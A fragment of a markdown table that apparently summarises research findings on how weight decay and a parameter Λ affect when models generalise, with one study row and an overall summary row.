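| Pracher and colleagues | When decay is weak or close to its upper limit | If test examples switch to correct at similar values of Λ | Not studied | Speeds up generalisation, then slows and prevents it |
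| **Overall** | **General, if something needed for generalisation changes slowly** | **Conditional** | **Common, but its value depends on the model** | **Conditional, even in direction** |
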